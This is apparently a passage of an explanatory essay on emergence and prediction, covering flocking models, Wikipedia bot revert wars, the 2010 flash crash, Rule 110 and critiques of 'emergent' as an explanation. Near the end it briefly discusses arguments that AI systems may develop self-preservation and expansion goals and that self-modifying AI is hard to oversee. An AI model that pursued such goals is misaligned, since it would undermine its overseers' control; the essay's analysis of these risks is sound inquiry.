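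Once someone has mapped the threshold, it is easy to predict whether a flock will form, just as one can predict that a very small colony of Pharaoh's ants will not keep up a trail. The flock's direction is harder to predict because the rule treats all directions alike, so the direction depends on accidents in the starting positions and the random errors. Predicting it would require running that exact flock with those exact errors.

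Physicists also had some reason to expect that no flock would form. The Mermin–Wagner theorem rules out this sort of order in two-dimensional systems at equilibrium whose parts interact only locally. The model's particles are not at equilibrium, because something keeps driving them forward. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) attributes the order to this motion, which in effect lets particles influence one another over long distances.

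It is less clear whether the change at the threshold is continuous or abrupt. Vicsek and colleagues concluded that v_a rises continuously from zero, roughly in proportion to (η_c − η)^0.45, where η_c is the noise at the threshold. According to *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018), later work showed that the change is abrupt, like a gas condensing into a liquid. *Mechanism of the Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in Self-Propelled Particles with Alignment* (Yan, 2024) still listed the nature of the transition as one of the model's open challenges.

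This matters to a forecaster because order that grows continuously gives early warning of more to come, while an abrupt change may give none. An abrupt change can also show hysteresis, meaning that the system's state depends on its history. If a flock forms when the noise is turned down to a certain level, turning the noise back up to that level may not break the flock up. After almost thirty years of work on a one-line rule, physicists were still discussing whether the change is continuous or abrupt.

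### Bots that undid each other's edits

Wikipedia's bots are programs that edit the encyclopedia automatically, for example by checking spelling or repairing links. Their programmers know exactly what instructions the bots follow. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted how often bots reverted, or undid, each other's edits in 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while the average for human editors was 3. Some pairs of bots went back and forth for years. The researchers thought this was probably because the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate, and they concluded that even simple bots can produce complex, unintended results.

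Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed out that the raw comparison is misleading, because bots make far more edits than people do. On English Wikipedia, about 0.2% of bots' edits were reverts of other bots, compared with a corresponding figure of about 8% for people.

More seriously, a revert need not be a disagreement. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) each drew on more than ten years of taking part in Wikipedia to find out what the bots had been doing. In 2009, for example, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and another editor later removed them. After each change, a bot updated an old link to point to the current title. The later update restored an earlier version of the page, so it counts as a revert, even though the two bots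 were running the same code and doing the same job.

Geiger and Halfaker collected every bot-on-bot revert in seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016. Among the reverts on articles, about 96% were routine link maintenance, and bots left about 94% unanswered. The researchers estimate that at most 4% were real conflicts, and more likely about 0.5%.

Some bots really did conflict. A bot called Mathbot kept lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a needlessly long form. FrescoBot, which tidied links across the encyclopedia, shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, through 41 reverts, before anyone noticed. In July 2016 a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT then put back. They reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times in four days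 on a single page.

Anyone who had read Mathbot's and FrescoBot's instructions side by side could have predicted their conflict. The 319 bots in Tsvetkova and colleagues' data for English Wikipedia make more than 50,000 pairs, which may be one reason nobody did. The conflict was weakly emergent only in the practical sense, since it followed from known rules but people found it by watching the bots.

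The dispute over the bots also shows why the choice of summary variable matters. Reverts are easy to count, and the count accurately describes one aspect of the bots' activity, but by Geiger and Halfaker's figures it overstates conflict by a factor of at least 25. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves believed that the conflict they described had ended by the time they wrote, because most of it involved links between language editions, which Wikipedia moved to a central database in 2013.

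### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the US stock market fell sharply and then largely recovered. Prices of E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 share index, dropped 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. In *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, the industry association SIFMA says the market had lost about $1 trillion in value at one point. Two weeks later, Schapiro (2010), the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that the episode was "unprecedented in its speed and scope".

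Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, which *The Flash Crash* (2010), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. According to the regulators, the trouble began at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company in an already volatile market started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

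That rule is sensible if high volume means there are plenty of buyers, but volume can also rise because traders are passing the same contracts around. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If traders then resell contracts to each other until volume doubles, the program sells 3,600, although nobody new wants to buy. The extra sales add to the volume, creating positive feedback.

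Something like this seems to have happened. In 14 seconds near the bottom of the fall, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading in the contract. Yet their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Offers to buy had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The disruption spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier.

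Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these accounts did not start the crash. The accounts' holdings rose and fell much as they had earlier in the week, and the day of the crash does not stand out on a chart of them.

Normal behaviour still made the crash worse. In a calm market, high-frequency traders often buy the last few contracts available at a given price just before the price moves. This speeds up the move by only a few milliseconds, but it makes trading more costly for market makers, slower firms that make their living by always being ready to buy and sell. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that market makers respond by limiting how many contracts they will hold, so they cannot absorb a very large sale. Once prices are falling steadily,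 the fast programs trade faster and push prices down further. This explanation fits the records, but the researchers could not measure the cost to market makers directly because the regulator had cut off academic access to the data.

The selling program's share of the blame is less clear. It sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall. Traders who were reducing their positions that day, rather than buying and reselling, together sold about 83,600 more contracts than they bought in those 13 minutes, so more than half of that selling came from other traders. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the two regulators, concluded that there was "no one culprit". SIFMA's later account also lists illegal manipulation of E-mini prices among the main causes. The official report agrees with Kirilenko and colleagues about the trigger, but it relied partly on an early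 version of their study, so it does not independently confirm their finding.

Economists had described this kind of event beforehand. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model in which a market can crash without any bad news. Constant availability is expensive for market makers in the model, so they keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden rush of sellers. The model shows that such crashes are possible, but it could not have been used to predict the one on 6 May 2010. The exchange where E-minis trade had installed an automatic pause for use when prices seemed about to cascade, which could work without a forecast of when or why a cascade would begin. The pause stopped trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

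### A rule with no shortcut

One obstacle to predicting the crash was that nobody had a copy of every trader's program. Complete knowledge of the rules does not always help, however. The clearest example belongs to a family of systems that are even simpler than the Game of Life. Each consists of a single row of cells, either alive (1) or dead (0). A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be in eight arrangements, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each arrangement, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is Rule 110:

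| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell's next state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name comes from the bottom row, because 01101110 is the number 110 in binary. Starting from one living cell, the rule gives:

```
Step 0    . . . . . . #
Step 1    . . . . . # #
Step 2    . . . . # # #
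Step 3    . . . # # . #
Step 4    . . # # # # #
Step 5    . # # . . . #
Step 6    # # # . . # #
```

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its state after, say, a million steps is to work through all million steps. This is close to Bedau's requirement that a weakly emergent state be derivable only by simulation. Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes in nature are why complex systems are so hard to understand (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*). He also conjectured, from computer experiments, that among the 256 rules, most of those with complicated behaviour are irreducible.

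In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110, like the Game of Life, is universal, meaning it can run any algorithm from a suitable starting row. Patterns travel along the row much as gliders travel across the grid in the Game of Life, and Cook found ways to arrange them so that their collisions carry out the steps of a simpler system already known to be universal.

Universality puts a firm limit on prediction. If someone had a method for predicting whether a given pattern will ever appear, and it worked for every starting row, they could encode any computer program in the starting row and use the method to find out whether the program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. The limit applies only to methods that have to work for every starting row. Some individual rows are easy to predict, such as a row with no living cells, which never changes.

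### Predicting less about more

Israeli and Goldenfeld doubted that forecasters need the details. Physical models are accurate only down to a certain scale anyway, and people usually want to know only what happens above it. So the two physicists tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with one symbol, and looked for a new rule that the symbols would follow. Such a rule counts only if running the original system and then summarising it always gives the same result as summarising it first and then running the new rule:

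C(f_A^(T·t)(a)) = f_B^t(C(a))

Here a is the starting row, f_A is the original rule, f_B is the new one, C is the summary, and T is the number of original steps that each new step replaces.

In Rule 146, for example, a cell is alive at the next step if it and both its neighbours are alive, or if it is dead and exactly one neighbour is alive. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and wrote 1 for a block if all three cells were alive, and 0 otherwise. Every three steps, these symbols change according to Rule 128, in which a 1 survives only if both its neighbours are also 1. Solid stretches of living cells therefore shrink from both ends. A stretch nine blocks long will be gone after five steps of Rule 128, or fifteen of Rule 146.

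You can check by hand why this works. Under Rule 146, three living cells in a row can come only from five at the step before. Solid stretches of three or more can therefore shrink, but they can't grow or form from scratch. The summary is exactly right about these stretches but gives no information about the random-looking patterns between them.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether the other 16 have none or whether finding one would only take more computing power. A coarse-graining does not always make prediction easier, because the new rule may be as hard to predict as the old one. One coarse-graining of rule 110 barely simplifies it, replacing the 64 possible states of a six-cell block with 63 symbols. Another records only whether a block reads 01010. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the only prediction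 is that any copies in the starting row will be gone after the first step.

The researchers call that prediction trivial, and it was the only case they found among the 256 rules in which a summary made a provably irreducible rule predictable. The summary of Rule 146 is more useful, but nobody had proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. The results show that a forecast is sometimes possible despite irreducibility, but not that a useful one is usually available.

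Physical systems are often easier to predict. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules. The path of any one molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature and pressure of the room are easy to predict because the irregularities of so many nearly independent motions cancel out. In May 2010, by contrast, traders' programs reacted to prices and volumes that other programs had just changed, so their actions reinforced one another instead of cancelling out.

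### Can a summary contain more than the details?

A good summary of a system saves work, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that it can also capture causes better than a full description of the parts. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The positions and speeds of all the particles in the room would be enough to predict the reading. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of particles was not, since countless others would have produced it too. This is a claim about causation, and it does not by itself imply that summaries give better forecasts.

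Hoel and co-authors introduced the theory in 2013, using a measure called effective information. To calculate it, one puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and sees how much those choices determine what happens next:

effective information = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the chosen state)

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of it.

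For example, a system might have four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves to one of those three at random, with equal chances, and from D it stays at D. If each starting state is equally likely, each state is also equally likely at the next step, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the system is known to have started in A, B or C, there are still three equally likely next states, or log₂3 = 1.58 bits. If it is known to have started in D, there is no uncertainty. The average is three-quarters of 1.58, or 1.19 bits. Knowing the starting state therefore reduces the uncertainty by 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits, which is the effective information.

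Merging A, B and C into a single state, M, leaves a system that always stays in the state where it starts, whether M or D. If it starts in each state half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, more than in the full description. Merging discards only the distinctions between A, B and C, which the random moves would have erased anyway.

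According to the review *Emergence* (2025), one group calculated the measure for networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species. The networks of multicellular organisms generally gained more from a large-scale description than those of single-celled organisms did.

Critics, including Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee in 2022, object that the result depends on how often one assumes each state to be chosen. In the four-state example, the gain comes entirely from a change in these proportions. The system started in D a quarter of the time in the full description and half the time after the merger. If the merged system starts in D a quarter of the time and in M three-quarters, it scores 0.81 bits and the gain disappears. The full description also scores 1 bit if the system starts in D half the time and in A, B and C a sixth of the time each.

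Hoel still recommends giving every state equal weight at each level of description. Someone testing whether a switch controls a light would not weight "on" and "off" by the number of atoms involved. But his revised theory of 2025 no longer needs that assumption. It starts from how sufficient and how necessary a cause is. A cause is sufficient to the extent that it makes its effect certain, and necessary to the extent that the effect would not occur without it. The theory averages both over the whole system, expresses them in terms of entropy, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. The score equals the information that the chosen states give about the next state, divided by log₂n, where n is the number of states.

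In the example, the full description scores 0.81/2, or 0.41. The merged one scores 1 with equal weights and 0.81 with the original proportions, so merging now raises the score in both cases. But with the original proportions, the starting state gives 0.81 bits about the next state whether or not the states are merged. The score rises only because the merged description has two states instead of four, so the 0.81 bits are divided by 1 instead of 2. The revised theory gives a higher score to a description that makes fewer useless distinctions. That is a merit in a summary, but it gives no new information to a forecaster who already has the full description.

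Finding the best summary is also hard. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the number grows very quickly as states are added. Nobody could try every grouping of the states of a market, so Hoel suggests shortcuts for larger systems.

### Looking for emergence in records

Calculating effective information requires a model of the system whose states can be set at will. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure for experimenters who have only records of what the parts did. The measure applies information decomposition, the method behind Riedl and Rosas's test, to prediction over time. The paper defines causal emergence as occurring when the whole helps to predict the future in a way that no single part does.

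Two coins that are tossed together repeatedly could be linked by a hidden mechanism that makes them match if they matched on the previous toss and differ if they differed. Each coin would look fair, and its last result wouldn't help predict its next. But anyone who looked at both coins could predict with certainty whether they would match on the next toss. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, because a property of the whole predicts its own future without predicting any part. If the mechanism instead made the left coin land heads whenever the pair had just matched, the whole would predict a part, which they call downward causation. They use "causation" to mean only that one thing helps predict another, so their definition doesn't require the sort of extra force that Bedau found magical.

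Full decompositions become impractical as the number of parts grows, so Rosas and colleagues also offer a simpler test for a chosen summary variable V:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [I(X₁ now; V later) + I(X₂ now; V later) + …]

I is the information one quantity gives about another, and X₁, X₂ and so on are the parts. If Ψ is above zero, V is emergent. For the matching coins, V gives 1 bit of information about its own future and neither coin alone gives any, so Ψ is 1.

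A result below zero is inconclusive, which is a serious weakness when the test is applied to flocks. When 300 particles are moving in nearly the same direction, each one's motion predicts the flock's next heading well. The test subtracts much the same information 300 times, so Ψ is far below zero for one of the best-known examples of emergence. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) is part of the continuing work on better measures.

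Hoel objects that measures of this type depend on how much the recorded data varied. If each component in a chain copies a signal to the next, and the signal never changes, the records contain no information in this sense, although every component fully controls the next. A forecaster has the same problem. Records of E-mini trading from the three days before the crash of 2010 cover well over a million trades, but all were made when buyers were easy to find.

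### What can be foreseen

The most reliable predictions are about what the rules forbid. Rule 110 can run any program, yet a short check of its table proves that it will never produce the pattern 01010, from any starting row. People who design a system can therefore choose rules that provably prevent the outcome they most want to avoid, which may be much easier than predicting the rest of the system's behaviour. Such a proof is only as reliable as the list of rules it is based on, and few real systems have a complete list.

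Averages are the next safest to predict, provided that the parts act more or less independently. Thresholds are harder, because measurements on one side can be a poor guide to behaviour on the other. This is also the worry about sudden jumps in AI ability. Researchers first have to find the threshold, by experiment or simulation, and check that it doesn't move as the system grows. Vicsek and colleagues did this by running their model at many noise levels and several sizes. It would be far more difficult for a system that exists in only one copy.

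Some quantities, such as the direction of a flock or the minute a market crashes, depend on the details that a summary leaves out. Many simulated runs can show how likely each outcome is, but people can only learn which one occurs by observing it. They can still measure how vulnerable the system is at a given moment. By 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, offers to buy E-minis had fallen below 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange could see this as it happened.

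Much depends on how soon someone notices outcomes like these and whether they can stop the system. The automatic pause interrupted the E-mini crash after 13 minutes. Mathbot and FrescoBot had no such safeguard, and their conflict lasted two and a half years, although it was far easier to predict than the crash.

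## Does calling something emergent explain it?

The instructions given to Mathbot and FrescoBot explain why they kept undoing each other's edits, without any need for the word "emergent". Whether the word ever explains anything matters here because one of its best-known critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is also one of the best-known proponents of the standard risk argument. He objects to using the word as an explanation, which is narrower than refusing to think about how large systems behave. Such a refusal would be good evidence that proponents neglect emergence.

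### An objection to a noun

In *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky (2007) accepts the verb in "X emerges from Y" if Y is a specific model with working parts. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, according to quantum electrodynamics, and people can judge that theory on its merits. He objects to the noun when people offer it as the whole explanation, as in "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" He calls emergence "the junk food of curiosity" because someone who accepts that sentence can predict nothing new about minds but may feel that they have learnt something.

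He also complains that the usual definition, high-level behaviour that arises from many interacting low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark. By that definition, calling a market crash emergent tells us only that it is larger than a quark, which does not explain the crash. For any sentence that contains the word "emergent", he suggests deleting the word to see whether the meaning changes, and also trying "magical" in its place.

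Saying that a colony's foraging is an emergent result of interactions between its ants adds very little to saying that it is a result of those interactions. Neither claim helps to predict whether the colony will switch to a shortcut. The word "emergent" also applies equally well to foraging by Argentine ants and red harvester ants, although Argentine ants can get stuck on a poor route and harvester ants adjust to a shortage within minutes. Knowing only that both kinds of foraging are emergent would give no reason to expect that difference.

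In the trail model, the colony's choice of route emerges from ants that lay and follow scent, and Deneubourg's formula gives the odds of an ant taking each branch at a fork. The model implies that a colony will settle on one of two equal branches, that the favoured branch will vary between trials, and that a shortcut added late will attract almost no ants. Experiments could have disproved any of these predictions.

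However, "emerges from" could also be replaced with "results from" without changing any prediction. Deleting the word therefore makes it easier to see whether there is a model, but it doesn't separate good explanations from bad ones.

Yudkowsky's improved sentence about ants is that models containing only individual ants, with no variables for the whole colony, successfully predict some of what colonies do. Some of the better models don't fit that description, because they don't track individual ants. The harvester ant model tracks the rate at which ants leave the nest, and the Pharaoh's ant model tracks the number at a feeder. The statement "a colony is made of ants" leaves out the fact that such short descriptions can predict some of what colonies do.

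### What the word rules out

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had rejected a useful word. *The Reality of Emergence* (2017), a reply on the forum LessWrong, compares "emergent" with "recursive". Quicksort, a standard way to sort a list, is recursive, meaning that it applies itself to smaller versions of the same problem. It picks one item, divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after, and sorts each group by the same method. Knowing that quicksort is recursive isn't enough to write it, but someone searching for it through all possible algorithms could skip every one that isn't recursive.

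The author argues that "emergent" narrows a search in the same way. The author defines a property of a whole as emergent if it comes from interactions between the parts and no part has it to any degree. Mass is not emergent, because particles have mass. If consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, no neuron is even slightly conscious, so finding a slightly conscious neuron would show that consciousness is not emergent.

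One reader answered that this would surprise only people who expected single neurons to be conscious. Taken literally, the definition also covers the distance between two oranges, since neither orange has it alone. A reader also suspected defenders of switching between the modest claim that some systems of neurons are conscious although no neuron is, and the bold claim that enough neurons, connected at random, are bound to become conscious. Others replied that there are positions in between, and that perhaps nobody holds the bold one.

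Ant colonies fit the modest claim but not the bold one. No ant compares the branches of a bridge, so it would be pointless to look for one that does, or to try to redirect the colony by removing a leader. This corrects the assumption that the queen gives orders. But a colony won't necessarily find the best route.

The comparison with recursion is fair up to a point. "Recursive" is much more informative than "emergent", because a programmer can check whether an algorithm applies itself, whereas people who call something emergent often disagree about what they mean. Knowing that the answer lies in the interactions is also only the start of the search. *Ontological novelty and emergence* gives the example of a lawnmower, which can mow grass although its spark plug can't. The lawnmower can't do anything that its parts can't do when organised and interacting. Explaining the mowing requires describing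 how those parts are organised.

### Ordinary metals and superconductors

A label is useful only if there are things it doesn't fit. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, a reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism (the magnetism of iron) as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism are emergent too, and that this was the problem. Another reader objected that the smaller pieces of a non-superconducting metal don't superconduct either, so nothing new has appeared.

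Readers were still arguing about this exchange in 2025, in the comments on an essay with a section called *Is Emergence Magic?*. "Non-superconductivity" could mean either ordinary conduction or only the absence of superconductivity. Ordinary conduction is emergent too, but two different behaviours can both be emergent without making the word empty, just as cats and whales can both be mammals. The mere absence of superconductivity isn't emergent, because the parts share that absence. Yudkowsky's reply seems to fail on either reading. His point about prediction still holds, because knowing that a metal's conduction is emergent doesn't help predict whether the metal will lose its resistance when it gets cold.

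The philosophers Franklin and Robertson have a more principled way to exclude things. They count viruses, trout and turkeys as emergent, but not "trout-turkeys", imaginary objects that combine a trout with a turkey. Their reason is that generalisations about viruses predict extremely well, while generalisations about trout-turkeys are of no use to anyone. For language models, Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergent" for cases where a model succeeds at a task and has also formed new coarse-grained representations inside its network. Under definitions like these, researchers can test whether something is emergent, but they still have to find out how it arose.

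### One function, many kinds of parts

The 2025 essay *Emergence Spirals* identifies emergence by what a system does. It points out that eyes have evolved independently in more than 20 species, from different components, yet all produce a picture of the physical world. A slime mould links its food sources with a network of tubes that can closely resemble Tokyo's railways. The essay treats this convergence on one function as confirmation of emergence. It doesn't count the heat and noise of traffic as emergent, because they add no complexity.

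Convergence is a poor test of emergence, though. The author compares the eye to a camera, which people design, and engineers planned Tokyo's railways with a view of the whole city. If planned and unplanned systems can reach the same result, the result can't show which kind a system is. The test also fails for the glider, which has no function. When different parts keep arriving at one function, it is more likely that they faced the same problem and that something kept the solutions that worked.

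One reader of the essay asked what the author meant by "complex", and by saying that an eye is more closely "aligned" with a large-scale phenomenon than with its parts. The author answered that an eye's function matters more than its cells, which differ from one kind of eye to another. Another reader objected that inventing a new concept and giving it an old name does nothing to answer criticism of the old one. The author replied that a vague idea deserves a better definition, and that Yudkowsky had rejected the useful part of the idea along with the bad. I think both the reader and the author are right, because a good definition can make the word useful but doesn't excuse people who misuse it.

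The author also called Yudkowsky's comparison with magic a straw man. A reader then searched the web for "the power of emergence" and found an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on the subject, called emergence "something magical" and gave ant colonies as a wonderful example. The author took "magical" as a figure of speech, and another reader complained that such a search is bound to turn up the silliest uses. But the philosopher John Heil makes much the same charge against scientists and philosophers in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science* (2025), accusing them of mistaking gaps in explanation for gaps in reality. Biologists who study ants mostly don't make this mistake. Gal and Kronauer, for example, put "emergence" in a title, but they also measured the temperatures at which colonies of different sizes left the nest.

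### Where useful order comes from

Yudkowsky (2008) also argued in *Worse Than Random* that evolution selected ant colonies as colonies, so their useful order came from selection and not just from ants gathering. He wrote that people talk as if evolution had shaped ants only for solitary life and a working colony appeared the first time they got together.

A reader pointed out that selection acts on the queen and the males, since the other ants don't reproduce. A made-up example shows how both can be right. Suppose that half the colonies in a population have workers that follow rule A, and half have workers that follow rule B. Colonies with rule A raise four new queens each, colonies with rule B raise six, and every new queen's colony follows the same rule as her mother's. Price's equation, which describes how selection changes a population, then gives the change in B's share as

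Δp = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here w is the number of new queens a colony raises, w̄ is its average, and z is 1 for a colony with rule B and 0 for one with rule A. The full equation has another term, for differences between parents and offspring, which is zero in this example. The covariance is the average of w × z, which is 3, minus the product of the two averages, 5 × 0.5. That leaves 0.5, and dividing by 5 gives 0.1, so B's share rises from 50% to 60% in one generation. After five generations it is about 88%. The workers have no offspring, but their rule spreads because colonies that use it raise more queens.

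Biologists often treat colonies as adapted wholes. According to Twyman and Gardner (2026), however, earlier mathematical work on groups as adaptive individuals assumed that the groups had no classes, so it did not apply to colonies with queens and workers. They provide a theory for such colonies by connecting Price's equation to the mathematics of optimisation.

Order can arise without selection. Nothing selected the glider in the Game of Life for its ability to travel, and Vicsek's particles flock although nothing rewards them for it. An ant mill is highly ordered, and it kills the ants in it. But Yudkowsky was writing about complex order that serves a function, and the Game of Life supports his claim. The R pentomino produces gliders by accident, but building a computer from such patterns takes careful arrangement.

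Some useful effects come from grouping alone. A quorum of fairly reliable ants that judge independently makes fewer mistakes than a single ant, and the same arithmetic would apply to strangers who had never been selected as a group. If the ants usually misjudged nest sites, though, a quorum would be wrong even more often than a single ant. Pooling judgements strengthens whatever tendency the members already have, and something still has to set the number of ants needed for a quorum.

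Results from experiments on real colonies are less clear-cut. A decoy is an extra option that should make no difference to a choice between two others, but often does. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that decoys had no effect on ant colonies, which surprised the researchers. This may be because each ant typically knows of only one option, so it can't make the misleading comparison. Selection could have favoured this resistance, or it could be a lucky side effect of the ants' ignorance, and the result is consistent with both. National Geographic's *Madness of Crowds Single Ants Beat Colonies at Easy Choices* describes research in which colonies did better than single ants when two nest sites were hard to tell apart, but worse when one site was clearly superior.

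Markets are a stronger counterexample. Traders who care only about their own profits can keep a city supplied with food, even though nothing selected them as a group. But each trader has aims and a good deal of intelligence, and people have been revising the rules of trade for centuries. Yudkowsky's claim holds for ant colonies, but it would be too strong as a rule for every collective.

### An ant colony and an AI on three tests

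On 31 May 2008, Yudkowsky posted *A Premature Word on AI*, in which he argued that building a friendly general AI is not an insurmountable problem. In the comments, one reader granted to another that ant colonies are optimisation processes too, meaning that they steer towards particular outcomes, and then proposed three tests of how dangerous such a process is.

One test is how small a target the process can hit. A colony can develop a certain social structure and reproduce it in a new colony, but people can paint the Mona Lisa and build rockets. The reader attributed the ants themselves to evolution, a much larger process. In *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky measures target size in bits. Hitting a target that random guessing would hit about once in 4,096 tries takes 12 bits of optimisation, because 2¹² = 4,096. By that measure, a colony that picks the shorter of two branches achieves 1 bit,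 and one that picks the best of three nests achieves about 1.6. Producing one particular ten-word sentence from a vocabulary of 1,000 words takes about 100 bits.

Another test is what the process aims at. A car factory hits a small target very reliably, but nobody fears it, because it doesn't aim to expand, copy itself or threaten anyone. The last test is whether the process can change its own power or aims. Colonies improve only slowly, through evolution, while an AI that could modify itself might change both greatly and quickly. The reader concluded that a self-modifying AI smarter than humans would surpass anything seen so far in power and capacity for change, and that its makers therefore need to get its aims right.

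The reader never applied the test of aims to the colony, which does worse on it than the factory. Colonies grow and found new colonies, and some fight their neighbours. Colonies don't threaten humanity, because their targets are small and they change slowly. That supports the reader's view that power and self-modification matter. The comparison is the same whether a system's abilities belong to one program or arise from thousands of ants.

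But the tests apply to one process at a time. The selling program of 6 May 2010 had a narrow task, no aim of expanding and no means of changing itself. It still helped set off a crash because of how other traders' programs responded to its sales.

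## What do critics say the arguments for AI catastrophe leave out?

Critics of the standard risk argument draw opposite lessons from how large systems behave. Some think the argument understates the danger or looks for it in the wrong place, because AI systems and the societies that use them are hard to steer even if nobody gives a machine a bad goal. Others think it overstates the danger. They think great power comes from large communities that hold many small pieces of knowledge, so no single AI system could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else.

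### The charge that people are looking in the wrong place

The people who make this charge mostly worry about AI catastrophe themselves. Their argument has three premises:

1. Trained neural networks, and the companies, markets and users around them, are complex adaptive systems, meaning systems of many interacting parts that adjust to each other and to their surroundings.
2. Complex adaptive systems often resist attempts to control them, or respond in ways that nobody expected.
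3. Such systems also tend to develop goals that nobody gave them, especially to preserve themselves and to grow.

They conclude that choosing a good goal for each AI system and engineering each component carefully won't be enough to make AI safe.

These critics support the claim about control with examples of interventions that failed. A city widens its roads, and the new lanes attract so many drivers that congestion gets worse. A park brings in a predator to reduce an invasive species, and the predator eats native animals too. Engineers usually guard against failure with reliable components, backups, and modules that keep a fault in one place. The critics argue that these methods work less well when the parts adapt to each other. Backups can also obstruct a deliberate change, as when a council closes a street and the traffic moves to the next one.

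Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply similar ideas to regulation and are especially concerned with failures that spread. Many products now run on foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies adapt to particular uses, so a flaw in one model can turn up in all the products built on it. Suppose ten services each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰. If they all run on one model and fail only when it does, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of failures is the same either way, so someone who tested the services one at a time would see no difference.

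Kolt and colleagues also describe feedback loops. Programs that predict house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then feed into the next predictions. The researchers expect more loops as AI models do more of the safety checks on other models, but they doubt anyone can forecast what those loops will look like.

### Is it more than a definition?

Sceptics object that the claim about control is nearly circular. If people call a system complex partly because they can't work out how it behaves, it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. Whether this objection succeeds depends on the definition of complexity. Kolt and colleagues quote Herbert Simon's 1962 definition, which already assumes much of the conclusion because it requires that the properties of the whole be difficult to infer from those of its parts. The objection does not apply to a definition that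 requires only interacting parts that adapt to each other, since a system could meet it and still be easy to control.

Researchers could lower a red harvester ant colony's foraging just by holding back returning ants. This comes close to a counterexample to the critics' claim that complex systems are hard to control, so the claim is one that evidence could contradict. But a list of failed interventions can't show how often the claim is true, because it leaves out the interventions that worked. The list also lacks comparisons. For example, the critics point out that the separate branches of the US government have extended their powers despite its modular design, but not how much further they would have extended them without the separation.

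Some critics also conclude that reductionism, meaning breaking a system into parts and analysing them, can't explain a complex system. But a reductionist can also write equations for how the parts interact and have a computer apply them repeatedly. Epidemiologists do this for non-linear systems, and researchers did it to model the trails of Pharaoh's ants. The critics make a stronger point when they advise investigators not to look for a single root cause of every accident, since the crash of 2010 probably didn't have one.

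Critics sometimes add that nobody can tell from a complex system's structure how it will fail. This claim is too strong, because the rule table for the cellular automaton Rule 110 is enough to rule out one pattern. A neural network has no such short table, so the advice to test it as well as study it is still sound.

### Correction by trial and error

Many of the critics' examples end after one attempt. A city that has built too many roads can charge a toll, watch what drivers do and adjust the price. The feedback that spoiled the first attempt also provides information for the next. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) is fairly hopeful for this reason. It argues that governing a complex adaptive system is a familiar problem, and that people have learnt a good deal about what works from ecosystems, economies, public health and cities.

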